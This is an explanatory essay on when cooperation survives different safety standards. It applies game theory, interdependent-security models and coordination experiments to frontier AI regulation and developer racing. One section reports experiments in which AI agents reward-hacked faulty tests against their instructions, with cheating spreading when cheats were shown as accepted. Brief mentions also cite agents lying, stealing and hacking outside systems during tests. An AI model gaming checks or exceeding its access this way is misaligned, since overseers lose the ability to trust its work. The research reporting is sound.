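# The stability of cooperation between parties with different safety standards

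## What it means to cooperate under different safety standards

Parties that face a common danger often agree that there should be a limit but disagree about what it should be. Two countries on the same river may both want clean water and still set different ceilings for the same pollutant. The study of stable cooperation under different safety standards covers when joint restraint lasts despite such differences, when it breaks down and what can repair it. It draws on game theory, law and political philosophy. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is a current case because governments and companies are writing different rules for the same few models.

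In April 2026 the American company Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic announced in the model's system card, the safety report published with it, that it would give access only to a limited set of vetted organisations. Its rival OpenAI had roughly the same kind of model in GPT-5.5. Britain's AI Security Institute tested both, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put them well above the earlier trend, in which the length of hacking task that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months. In a simulated attack on a company network, a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 out of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 out of 10.

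Two such developers could be subject to different laws. An early text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models in the state. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets a large developer release a model once it has published a report on the model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. The developer under the New York text would have to wait, while the one under the California law could publish its report and release its model the same day. If it did, the first developer would lose customers by waiting and protect few people.

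New York's legislators dropped that clause, so this conflict never arose in practice. But *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly concluded from the Mythos case that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to hold the model back, and that another company might have decided otherwise. The decision to hold it back also did not stem from Anthropic's own scaling policy, according to a statement in the system card quoted by a commenter on the LessWrong post *anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do i think*.

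### Cooperation, equilibrium and stability

A safety standard specifies what a party must do or show before proceeding with a risky activity, who judges the result, and on what evidence. Parties cooperate when each accepts a burden or delay because the others do the same and all are safer as a result.

Whether the parties keep cooperating depends on what each could gain by stopping. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to release a model immediately or wait until outside testers have finished with it. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

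| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by releasing. A does better by releasing in both cases, and so does B. They end up with 1 each, although each would get 3 if both waited. This outcome is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices in which neither party could do better by changing its own choice alone.

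But developers release more than one model, and what A does today affects what B does next time. Suppose each party waits until the other fails to wait, and then releases in every later round. A party that keeps to this arrangement earns 3 in every round, while a party that breaks it earns 4 once and then 1 in every later round. If *p* is the chance that another round follows, keeping to the arrangement is worth 3/(1−*p*) in total and breaking it is worth 4 + *p*/(1−*p*), so keeping to it is at least as good whenever *p* is one third or more. Cooperation is then stable, because neither party gains by breaking the arrangement, given how the other would respond.

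All of this assumes that A and B mean the same thing by "waiting". Suppose A's standard requires outside testers to finish, while B's requires only a published report. B publishes its report and releases, believing it has cooperated. A sees B's release as a defection and releases in response, which B then sees as a defection by A. From the next round on, both earn 1, although neither has broken a rule it had accepted.

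### Four kinds of divergence

Divergence between safety standards can lie in strictness, in what they measure, in the evidence they require or in who decides.

Differences in strictness are the easiest to see, because the parties regulate the same thing but set different limits. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's final law gives 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, but uses the same thresholds as California's to decide which developers it covers. Parties that differ only in strictness can in principle agree on a limit between their own.

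When safety standards measure different dangers, there is no midpoint between them for the parties to agree on. The American federal government's voluntary scheme, set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), selects models by their advanced cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but gave expert help with a biological weapon. The state laws cover both cyber and biological dangers. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models also covers risks to fundamental rights and the risk of large-scale manipulation.

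Parties that measure the same thing may still accept different evidence. AISI limits its models to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) on each task so that it can compare results over time, and it acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. With the limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks. Without it, the model also succeeded on every attempt at the sixth. Results also depend on which version of a model is tested. No model had completed both of AISI's simulated networks until the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Two regulators could therefore apply the same risk threshold to the same danger and reach opposite verdicts on one model, if one accepts a test of an early version with few tokens and the other requires a test of the final version with many.

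Safety standards also differ in who makes the judgments. California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) traces this approach to an earlier report on frontier AI policy for the state. Illinois requires an independent auditor. In the federal scheme, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the EU Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, has insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

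Safety standards can diverge in several ways, so there may be no single answer to which of two regimes is stricter. CSIS found that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) called the American approach more onerous, because a draft federal bill would require assessment by an independent third party, while the EU lets manufacturers declare their own conformity. Dunne's comparison relies on a bill that Congress has not passed and on the EU's rules for high-risk products, which have a carve-out for general-purpose models. The two judgements are still compatible, because CSIS compared what the rules cover and Dunne compared who assesses compliance.

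### Three causes, and why the cure depends on the cause

Parties have different safety standards because they disagree about the danger, have different values, or find the same precaution a greater burden for some than for others. When a party refuses something because of its standards, an outside observer may not be able to tell which of these reasons is behind the refusal.

Suppose a proposed rule would make every developer wait 60 days for an outside test, and that the test would catch a fault that might otherwise cause a disaster. Leaving rivals aside, a developer has reason to accept the rule when *p* × *H* is greater than *c*, where *p* is now its estimate of the chance of disaster, *H* is how bad it considers the disaster and *c* is how much it loses by waiting. Each cause of divergence changes one term.

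| Developer | Chance of disaster (*p*) | Weight of disaster (*H*) | *p* × *H* | Cost of waiting (*c*) | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of the rule | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| Different belief | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 2 | No |
| Different values | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Different cost | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 15 | No |

Evidence can change the mind of the developer with the different belief. That developer will accept once it puts the chance above 1 in 500. A jointly run test might raise its estimate above that level or lower the supporter's estimate below it, and either result would end the dispute.

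Such a test does not help with the developer whose values differ, since it already agrees about the facts. It needs either a trade, in which it accepts the wait in return for something worth more than 1 to it, or a different rule that both sides can accept for their own reasons. The last developer shares the supporter's beliefs and values but cannot afford a 60-day delay. If the cost falls in proportion to the delay, a 30-day test would cost it 7.5 and it would agree. The remedies overlap somewhat, since a large enough payment would win over any of the three, but more evidence of danger would not change the decision of a firm that is already convinced and short of money.

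All three causes appear among AI companies and their critics. Their beliefs differ about AI systems that design and train their successors, which Anthropic has described as plausible but uncertain and OpenAI has predicted by March 2028. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*.

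In February 2026, Anthropic opposed the Pentagon's use of AI for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* recounts that OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal within hours. The dispute involved values, because no safety test can settle whether a machine should choose whom to kill. But OpenAI claimed to have negotiated its own safeguards, so the two companies' values may be closer than their conduct suggests.

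The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express in September 2026 that financial pressure can speed a developer up or slow it down. A company whose funding depends on showing growth has reason to release sooner, while one whose computing bills exceed its funds may postpone training.

It is hard to tell which cause applies, because parties have reasons to misstate it. Sacks charged that Anthropic's warnings concealed a wish to sideline competitors through regulation. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe was milder in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, saying that many of the views are "very genuinely held" but that the big laboratories also have commercial positions to defend against cheaper rivals. A shared test helps somewhat, because if a party asks for evidence, gets it and still objects on the same grounds, belief was probably not the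 real obstacle.

### Divergence is not cheating

A party cheats when it breaks a rule it has accepted, or hides what it did. A party that diverges may follow its own rule and still fall short of someone else's. For example, a developer that discovers a critical incident on 1 March 2027, with no immediate threat to life, and reports it on 11 March meets California's deadline with days to spare but misses New York's by a week. If only California's law applies to the developer, it has not cheated. But an observer in New York who has heard nothing by 5 March cannot tell whether the developer is following California's law or hiding the incident.

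Cheating and divergence call for different responses. A penalty may deter a cheat, but penalizing divergence punishes a party for following its own law, and that party is likely to see the penalty as an unprovoked attack. To tell the two apart, each side needs to know what rule the other follows as well as what it does. California's law helps because large developers must publish their safety frameworks and face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for offences that include materially false statements about compliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

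Secrecy makes safety standards harder to compare. The federal benchmark for cyber capabilities is classified, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the administration had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. A foreign government could hardly tell whether an American developer had met that standard, let alone whether the standard resembled its own.

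### What a frontier developer must do in the EU, the United States and China

The rules in force in December 2026 differ in all four ways.

| | Before and during training | Before release | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Assess and reduce serious risks; secure the model | Evaluate the model | The developer; outside evaluators under the voluntary Code, with exceptions |
| **US, federal** | No general duty; some companies have promised to monitor their models | No general duty; developers may offer the government up to 30 days' access | The NSA director decides which models the scheme covers |
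| **US, California** | Large developers publish a safety framework and report on risks from internal use | Large developers publish a report on the model | The developer; the state can check its claims |
| **China** | Providers of public services follow rules on training data and its labelling | Some public services need a security assessment and a filing | Regulators |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Code of Practice explains these duties in more detail for companies that sign it. It calls for outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer cannot find qualified experts.

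Nearly all of Washington's AI safety measures are voluntary. The June 2026 order rules out using its scheme to create a mandatory licence for new models. On September 29 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, an internal team to check them, independent outside evaluation and oversight by a board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it names no common auditor and no single testing method. Each company could therefore honour it differently. The government can also impose binding restrictions, as it did on June 12 when it used an export control directive to block access to two Anthropic models for people who are not US citizens.

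Most binding safety duties in the United States come from state law. California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a legal survey from late November. The federal bills had not become law at that point. *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that all three states let developers meet certain duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. A general duty to withhold a model that is too dangerous does not have broad support among the states.

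China's binding rules apply more to services than to models. A company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China may need a security assessment and a filing before launch, and regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. Zhao pointed out that publishing only a model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run it, may not clearly count as providing such a service. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which is non-binding guidance, mentions models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments and recommends that developers validate safety during training.

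American companies worry about those dangers too, and the overlap is not new. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents collected in April 2024 and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. This agreement matters, but governments and companies can name a risk without stating how likely they think it is. In the example above, a supporter and an opponent of the 60-day rule could both have signed the same list of dangers.

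A developer can therefore fully satisfy one of these regimes and fail another without deceiving anyone. This raises the questions of whether cooperation survives the difference in standards and, if it does not, what can restore it.

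## How one party's weak precautions affect everyone else's

Some harms stay with the party that causes them. If a country's welfare office uses a chatbot that handles one regional dialect badly, the harm falls on claimants in that country. A neighbour with a stricter fairness standard may disapprove, but its own claimants are no worse off. Companies might move to wherever the rules are cheapest to follow, but the neighbour would then lose business rather than safety.

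Different safety standards threaten cooperation when harm can spread between parties, because a party can follow a strict rule and still suffer from someone else's loose one. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) recounts that terrorists checked in a bag containing the bomb at Malta, where security was minimal, and that it travelled through Frankfurt to London. Neither Frankfurt nor London inspected the bag, because staff at each airport assumed that the airport of origin had done so.

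### Weakest-link, additive and best-effort risks

How much one careless party matters depends on how the parties' precautions combine. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) describes several ways, three of which come from earlier work by Hirshleifer and Varian. With a weakest-link risk, the least careful party determines everyone's protection, as when one weak password lets an intruder into a whole company network. With an additive risk, protection depends on everyone's combined effort. With a best-effort risk, the most careful party's effort protects everyone.

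The table shows the difference for three parties whose precautions rate 9, 9 and 3 on an invented scale of 10.

| Risk | Joint protection now | If the party at 3 moves to 6 | If a party at 9 moves to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link (the lowest counts) | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Additive (the average counts) | 7 | 8 | 7.3 |
| Best-effort (the highest counts) | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Theft of model weights is close to a weakest-link risk when several developers hold models of similar capability, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in spring 2026. A thief needs only one copy and will look for the least guarded one. If one developer is far ahead of the rest, most of the danger depends on that developer's security.

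An AI agent, a model that acts on its own through software tools, also needs only one way out of its developer's control. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026). Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI contained its agents. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reported that Anthropic and Meta have confirmed hacking incidents during internal tests too.

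Scam messages written with AI are closer to an additive risk, because the total depends on what all the providers let through. But if scammers can easily switch providers, the loosest filter matters most. Fixing software flaws depends on the best effort, because once one company has found a flaw and shared the fix, everyone can install it. Differences in standards do little damage there and may even help if the parties search in different places.

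### When a precaution is worth taking

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models harms that spread from one party to another. Two parties, A and B, each decide whether to take a precaution that costs *c*. A party that goes without it has a chance *p* of causing itself a disaster, with loss *L*, and a chance *q* of causing one for the other party. The precaution removes both dangers, but it does not protect a party from the other's failures. A second disaster adds no further loss, as when a plane has already been destroyed.

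A's expected cost depends on what both parties do.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | *c* | *c* + *qL* |
| **A is careless** | *pL* | *pL* + (1−*p*)*qL* |

The term (1−*p*) appears because B's failure only costs A something extra if A has not already suffered a disaster of its own.

If B is careful, A does better with the precaution whenever *c* is below *pL*. If B is careless, A's expected loss is *c* + *qL* with the precaution and *pL* + (1−*p*)*qL* without it, so A does better with the precaution only when *c* is below *pL*(1−*q*). This limit is lower because A's precaution is wasted whenever B's failure would have caused the disaster anyway.

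Let *p* and *q* both be 0.2 and *L* be 1,000. A will then spend up to 200 on the precaution if B is careful but only up to 160 if B is careless, and the same holds for B. The outcome depends on what the precaution costs each of them.

| A's cost | B's cost | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 180 | Both careful, or both careless |
| 150 | 180 | Both careful |
| 180 | 210 | Both careless |
| 150 | 210 | A careful, B careless |

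When the precaution costs each party 180, each is willing to take it if the other does, but not alone. Each pays 180 if both take it and expects to lose 360 if neither does. Unlike in the release game, neither party gains by abandoning a precaution that the other keeps, even in a single round, so cooperation depends on their confidence in each other.

If A's cost falls to 150, A takes the precaution whatever B does. B will spend up to 200 when A is careful, so it takes the precaution too. If instead B's cost rises to 210, B never takes it. A will spend no more than 160 when B is careless, so it doesn't take the precaution at its cost of 180. Each then expects to lose 360, more than either would have spent if both had taken the precaution.

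The parties' costs differ by 30 in both of these cases, but the difference secures joint care in one and prevents it in the other. The effect of a cost difference depends on whether it makes one party certain to take care or certain to be careless.

Different beliefs about the danger can have the same effect as different costs. Suppose the precaution costs each party 180. If A puts its own chance of disaster at 0.25, it will spend up to 200 even when its partner is careless, so it takes the precaution and B follows. If A puts the chance at 0.15, it will spend at most 150 whatever B does, so neither party takes the precaution. A party whose stricter safety standard comes from a gloomier view of the danger can therefore keep a partner that doesn't share that view taking precautions, provided the partner believes the stricter party will stick to its standard.

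When the precaution costs A 150 and B 210, A takes it and B doesn't, and neither gains by changing. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, work out when parties with different costs and risks reach this outcome. It is stable but not cooperation, since A bears the whole burden. A expects to lose 350, of which 200 comes from B's carelessness, while B would lose only 10 by taking the precaution. If A paid B any amount between 10 and 200 to take the precaution, both would be better off.

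### More parties, and better shields

Adding parties makes little difference if each failure can do damage only once. A bomb in a transferred bag destroys one plane, so the chance that a particular airline receives it does not keep growing as the number of careless airlines rises. With the numbers above, if all the other airlines are careless, an airline will spend at most 160 when there are two airlines and about 164 when there are very many.

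A computer virus can damage every machine it reaches. Kunreuther and Heal show that the value of protecting one machine therefore shrinks towards nothing as the number of unprotected machines grows. If no one else is protected, the most a party should spend on protection falls from 160 with two parties to about 82 with five and 27 with ten. Stolen model weights and escaped AI agents seem closer to a virus than to a bomb, because they can be copied. A careful developer would then have less and less reason to take precautions as the number of careless developers grew.

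All this assumes that a precaution gives only partial protection. The Israeli airline El Al screened transferred bags as well as its own, which protected it from other airlines' failures. A party that can protect itself this way has more reason to do so when others are careless. In the example, it would spend up to 360 on this protection if its partner were careless, but only 200 if its partner were careful, so neither carelessness nor care would spread between them.

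### Tipping and the minimum critical coalition

Parties may be stuck in the careless equilibrium even though all of them would prefer the careful one. Tipping occurs when a change by one or a few parties leads all the others to change. In an example from Heal and Kunreuther's 2004 paper, screening bags costs two small airlines 85 each and costs a third airline, which passes far more danger on to the others, 200. While the third airline is careless, the small airlines would pay at most 63 each for screening, so nobody screens. If a regulator makes the third airline screen, the small airlines would pay up to 90 each, so they start screening voluntarily. Expected costs fall from 433 to 85 for each small airline and from 352 to 200 for the third.

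The change can also happen in steps, which Heal and Kunreuther call cascading. If screening costs one of the small airlines 95, the third airline's change is not enough to persuade it to screen, but the other small airline does start screening. Once both of its partners screen, the reluctant airline will spend up to 100, so it starts screening too.

A critical coalition is a group of parties that, by taking precautions, makes precautions worthwhile for everyone else. It is a minimum critical coalition if no smaller group would have this effect. Heal and Kunreuther prove that, under certain conditions, any minimum critical coalition consists of the parties that spread the most harm, added in order from the most harmful until the rest also find precautions worthwhile. The conditions are that each party's carelessness hurts all the others equally, that the damage does not depend on whether the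 others are careful, and that the ranking of parties by harm stays the same as more of them join the coalition.

An alliance of parties that were already careful does not lead anyone else to become careful, because the others were already responding to those parties' conduct. A small developer with loose security matters less than a large one if the small developer's models could do little harm when stolen.

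Heal and Kunreuther also claim that the cheapest coalition to persuade is the smallest one, but their proof shows only that the cheapest coalition has no unnecessary members. One large party might be able to lead everyone else to become careful, but need a payment of 15 to become careful itself. Two smaller parties might together have the same effect and need only 2 each. The smallest coalition would then cost 15, and the cheapest would cost 4. An organiser with little money may therefore do better to begin with parties that are nearly willing.

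Penalties can also remove the equilibrium in which neither party takes the precaution. If the precaution costs each party 180, a fine of just over 20 for going without it would be enough. Making parties pay for the damage they do to others would be a stronger incentive. But Kunreuther and Heal point out that someone must first establish who caused the loss, which took months of forensic work in the Lockerbie case. Fines and liability also need an authority over both parties, which sovereign states usually lack. An industry association could instead tell its members to refuse bags from airlines that do not screen them.

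Deliberate attackers change each party's incentives because they look for the least protected target. This makes tipping easier in the 2004 model, because each airline that improves its security leaves the remaining ones more exposed. Thieves who want model weights may put similar pressure on the laboratories that are slowest to improve.

### Weakest-link games in the laboratory

When both joint care and joint carelessness are stable, the payoffs alone do not determine which one people will reach. The best-known test is in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Each participant chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Any effort level was an equilibrium if the whole group chose it, but each person earned $1.30 if all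 chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1. A person who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned $0.10.

Seven groups of 14 to 16 people played a minimum effort coordination game for ten rounds. They could not talk, and after each round they learned the group's lowest effort. *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2011) reports that the lowest effort never exceeded 4 in any group and never stayed above 1 for more than three rounds. Yet only 2% of participants opened with 1, the lowest possible effort, while 31% opened with 7, according to figures in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997).

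Pairs did better. Players who kept the same partner settled on 7, while those who changed partners every round showed little trend. Crawford explains why group size matters with a simpler game, in which high effort pays 2 if everybody joins in and 0 otherwise, while low effort always pays 1. High effort is therefore better if the chance that everybody joins in is above one half. If each other player has a 95% chance of joining in, high effort is clearly better for someone with one partner. With 15 others, the chance that all of them join in is only 46%, so low effort is better.

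Van Huyck and colleagues also temporarily removed the cost of high effort. Groups quickly reached the best outcome, but effort collapsed again once the cost returned, according to *When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006). A temporary subsidy for safety work might fail in the same way.

Later experimenters found several ways to restore high effort. Weber began with groups of two and added people slowly, telling newcomers how the group had done, and the resulting large groups still coordinated well. Brandts and Cooper found that bonuses helped groups escape a low-effort trap, but large bonuses worked no better than small ones, and communication worked better than either. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit had an outside adviser recommend the highest effort. In groups with fixed membership, this worked if everyone received the advice and also heard it read aloud,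 so they knew the others had heard it too. When membership changed from round to round, advice was not enough and only a bonus worked.

In an experiment by Blume and Ortmann, players in groups of nine announced their intended efforts before each round. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit stress that only one group in eight kept to the maximum effort of 7 throughout, whereas Devetag and Ortmann take the experiment as evidence that such announcements help. They can both be right, since announcements may raise effort without keeping every group at the maximum. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is likely to be the exception outside the laboratory, because people there can usually talk, watch each other and meet again.

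There are few frontier AI developers, and they can talk and deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them an advantage over the 15 strangers in the 1990 experiments, who could not talk to each other. But the participants in those experiments all had the same payoffs and used the same scale, so a 7 meant the same thing to everyone. Developers with different safety standards have no shared scale, so one may rate its own precautions a 7 while its partners rate them a 3.

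### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Carelessness can also spread by example, even when the value of taking precautions hasn't changed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them running on one OpenAI model. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and required them to report any task they could not complete properly.

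Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats in the record still cheated.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread, but their timing mattered. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record already showed it as accepted.

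The spread had limits. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on their next problem. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. The Indian Express described a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents in which a cheat spread within about an hour, but some agents then audited fraudulent proofs, warned others and organised boycotts.

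These experiments are only an analogue of parties having different safety standards. Vaid gave every agent the same rule, so an agent that cheated broke it, whereas a developer with a lower standard may be following its own. The mechanism also differs from the one in Kunreuther and Heal's model, because a teammate's cheating did not make honest work less useful. It showed the other agents a method that worked and, when the record marked it as accepted, suggested that they were allowed to use it. A regulator that publicly approves a model after light testing might send developers elsewhere a similar signal, but an experiment on this would need agents that work under different rules and can see what each other's judges accept.

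## Racing and restraint when parties disagree about the danger

The developer of a dangerous technology chooses its speed as well as its precautions, and it can change speed when it sees what a rival is doing. Its choice depends partly on how dangerous it thinks speed is, and experts can differ widely about that. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that Hans Bethe was convinced it would not, while Enrico Fermi joked on the way to the first test that he put the chance at about 10%. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance was above roughly three in a million.

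Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early formal model of such a race for AI in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as a model in which each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest score wins, and the winner's safety alone determines the chance of disaster. Cutting safety improves a team's chances of winning but encourages its competitors to cut theirs. Because teams cannot respond to each other's choices, the model cannot show whether restraint would last.

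### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. The safety threshold, the capability that current safety work can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A firm is pacing when its capability stays at the threshold as the threshold rises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to do this in September 2026.

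The frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can occur at any moment, at a rate called the hazard. A hazard of 0.9 means a 59% chance of disaster within one unit of time, and a hazard of 0.3 means a 26% chance. Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever was ahead.

Until then, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at the rate e^(α*A* − β*B*). Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*. Development costs nothing, so the only direct benefit of slowing down is a lower risk of disaster.

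Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria that hold from any starting point and in which each firm responds only to the current capabilities and safety threshold. They compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are both at the threshold advance together as it rises. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to stop and wait.

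### Why there are two cutoffs

For simplicity, suppose the hazard is the same at every point above the threshold, and both firms slow down from 1 to *g*. Each firm's profits grow more slowly because its own capability rises more slowly, but it recovers part of that loss because its rival has slowed down too. Each firm's profit growth falls by a net (1−*g*)(α−β), and both firms escape the hazard.

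If the hazard is below that cost, both firms would rather race, and pacing cannot last because either firm can race without the other's consent. A firm that races from a tie sets the frontier itself, and its profits rise if its rival falls behind.

A firm that slows down while its rival races recovers none of what it gives up, so it loses (1−*g*)α. It may still gain if it is ahead and on the threshold, because it keeps the frontier safe until its rival catches up. When the hazard is above (1−*g*)α, the benefit of this brief safety outweighs the loss, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

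Between the two cutoffs, both strategies are equilibria. If α is 2, β is 1, *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 3, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the firms start tied at the threshold, pacing together is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α−β)) and racing together is worth 1/(*r* − α + β + hazard), both in multiples of a firm's initial rate of profit.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
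| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms prefer pacing but can get stuck in a race. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a leader that is 0.1 ahead of a rival that always races. The leader gets 0.340 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races, but 0.345 if it races from the start, so it races. As in the weakest-link experiments, each party would show restraint if it expected the other to do the same.

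Firms that begin cooperating late may no longer benefit from pausing. With a hazard of 0.9, two tied firms already above the threshold gain from waiting for safety work to catch up only if the wait is shorter than about 0.12 units of time. They would give up growth during a longer wait while still facing the danger.

At a hazard of 0.3, no equilibrium keeps the firms on the threshold forever. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that firms race forever in every equilibrium if they discount the future heavily enough, which with these numbers means an *r* above 4.7. When *r* is 3, their proof does not rule out temporary restraint.

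### One worried firm and one unworried firm

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise assume that two rival countries perceive the risks and benefits identically. The following illustration keeps Fudenberg and Koh's payoffs but lets the firms hold different beliefs, with each firm aware of what the other believes. This goes beyond what Fudenberg and Koh prove.

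Suppose the firms are level on the threshold, but one believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.3. The less worried firm expects 0.435 from racing and 0.4 from pacing, so it races.

The worried firm would get 0.4 if both firms paced, but the unworried firm races. If the worried firm paces alone, the unworried firm sets the frontier and the danger is as great as if both raced, so the worried firm expects only 0.256. If it races, it expects 0.345. Its best reply is therefore to race too, although it believes disaster is more likely than not within one unit of time.

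Greater worry would not change this reply, because slowing down from a tie removes none of the danger. Greater worry can change the decision of a firm that is ahead. With a lead of 0.1 and a believed hazard of 1.2, that firm expects 0.322 from pacing until its rival catches up and 0.313 from racing immediately, so it would pace for 0.2 units of time and then race.

Polborn proves a similar result for parties with different values. His players choose how tightly to restrict a technology that could destroy them all, and they differ in how much they want to win compared with how much they fear catastrophe. In every equilibrium where no player randomises, they all choose the same level of restriction, and the most reckless player's preferences alone determine which levels can last.

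Evidence could restore restraint between the two firms without making them fully agree about the hazard. The unworried firm only has to raise its estimate from 0.3 to 0.5 for pacing to be worth as much to it as racing. But if the evidence persuaded both firms that the hazard was 0.4, the worried firm would also lose its reason to pace.

Waiting for evidence from the race itself is slow and dangerous. An observer who began with equal confidence in 0.3 and 0.9 would still give the higher figure a 35% chance after one unit of racing without a disaster. Firms may nevertheless want a rival to take that risk for them. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can make firms deploy too early, but can also make them hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

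The worried firm could pay the unworried firm to pace, even if neither changed its mind about the danger. By their own estimates, the unworried firm loses 0.035 by pacing and the worried firm gains 0.055, so any payment between those amounts would leave both better off. The worried firm would have to pay in instalments, since its rival could take a lump sum and then race. If the worried firm put the hazard below about 0.74, its gain would be too small to cover the unworried firm's loss.

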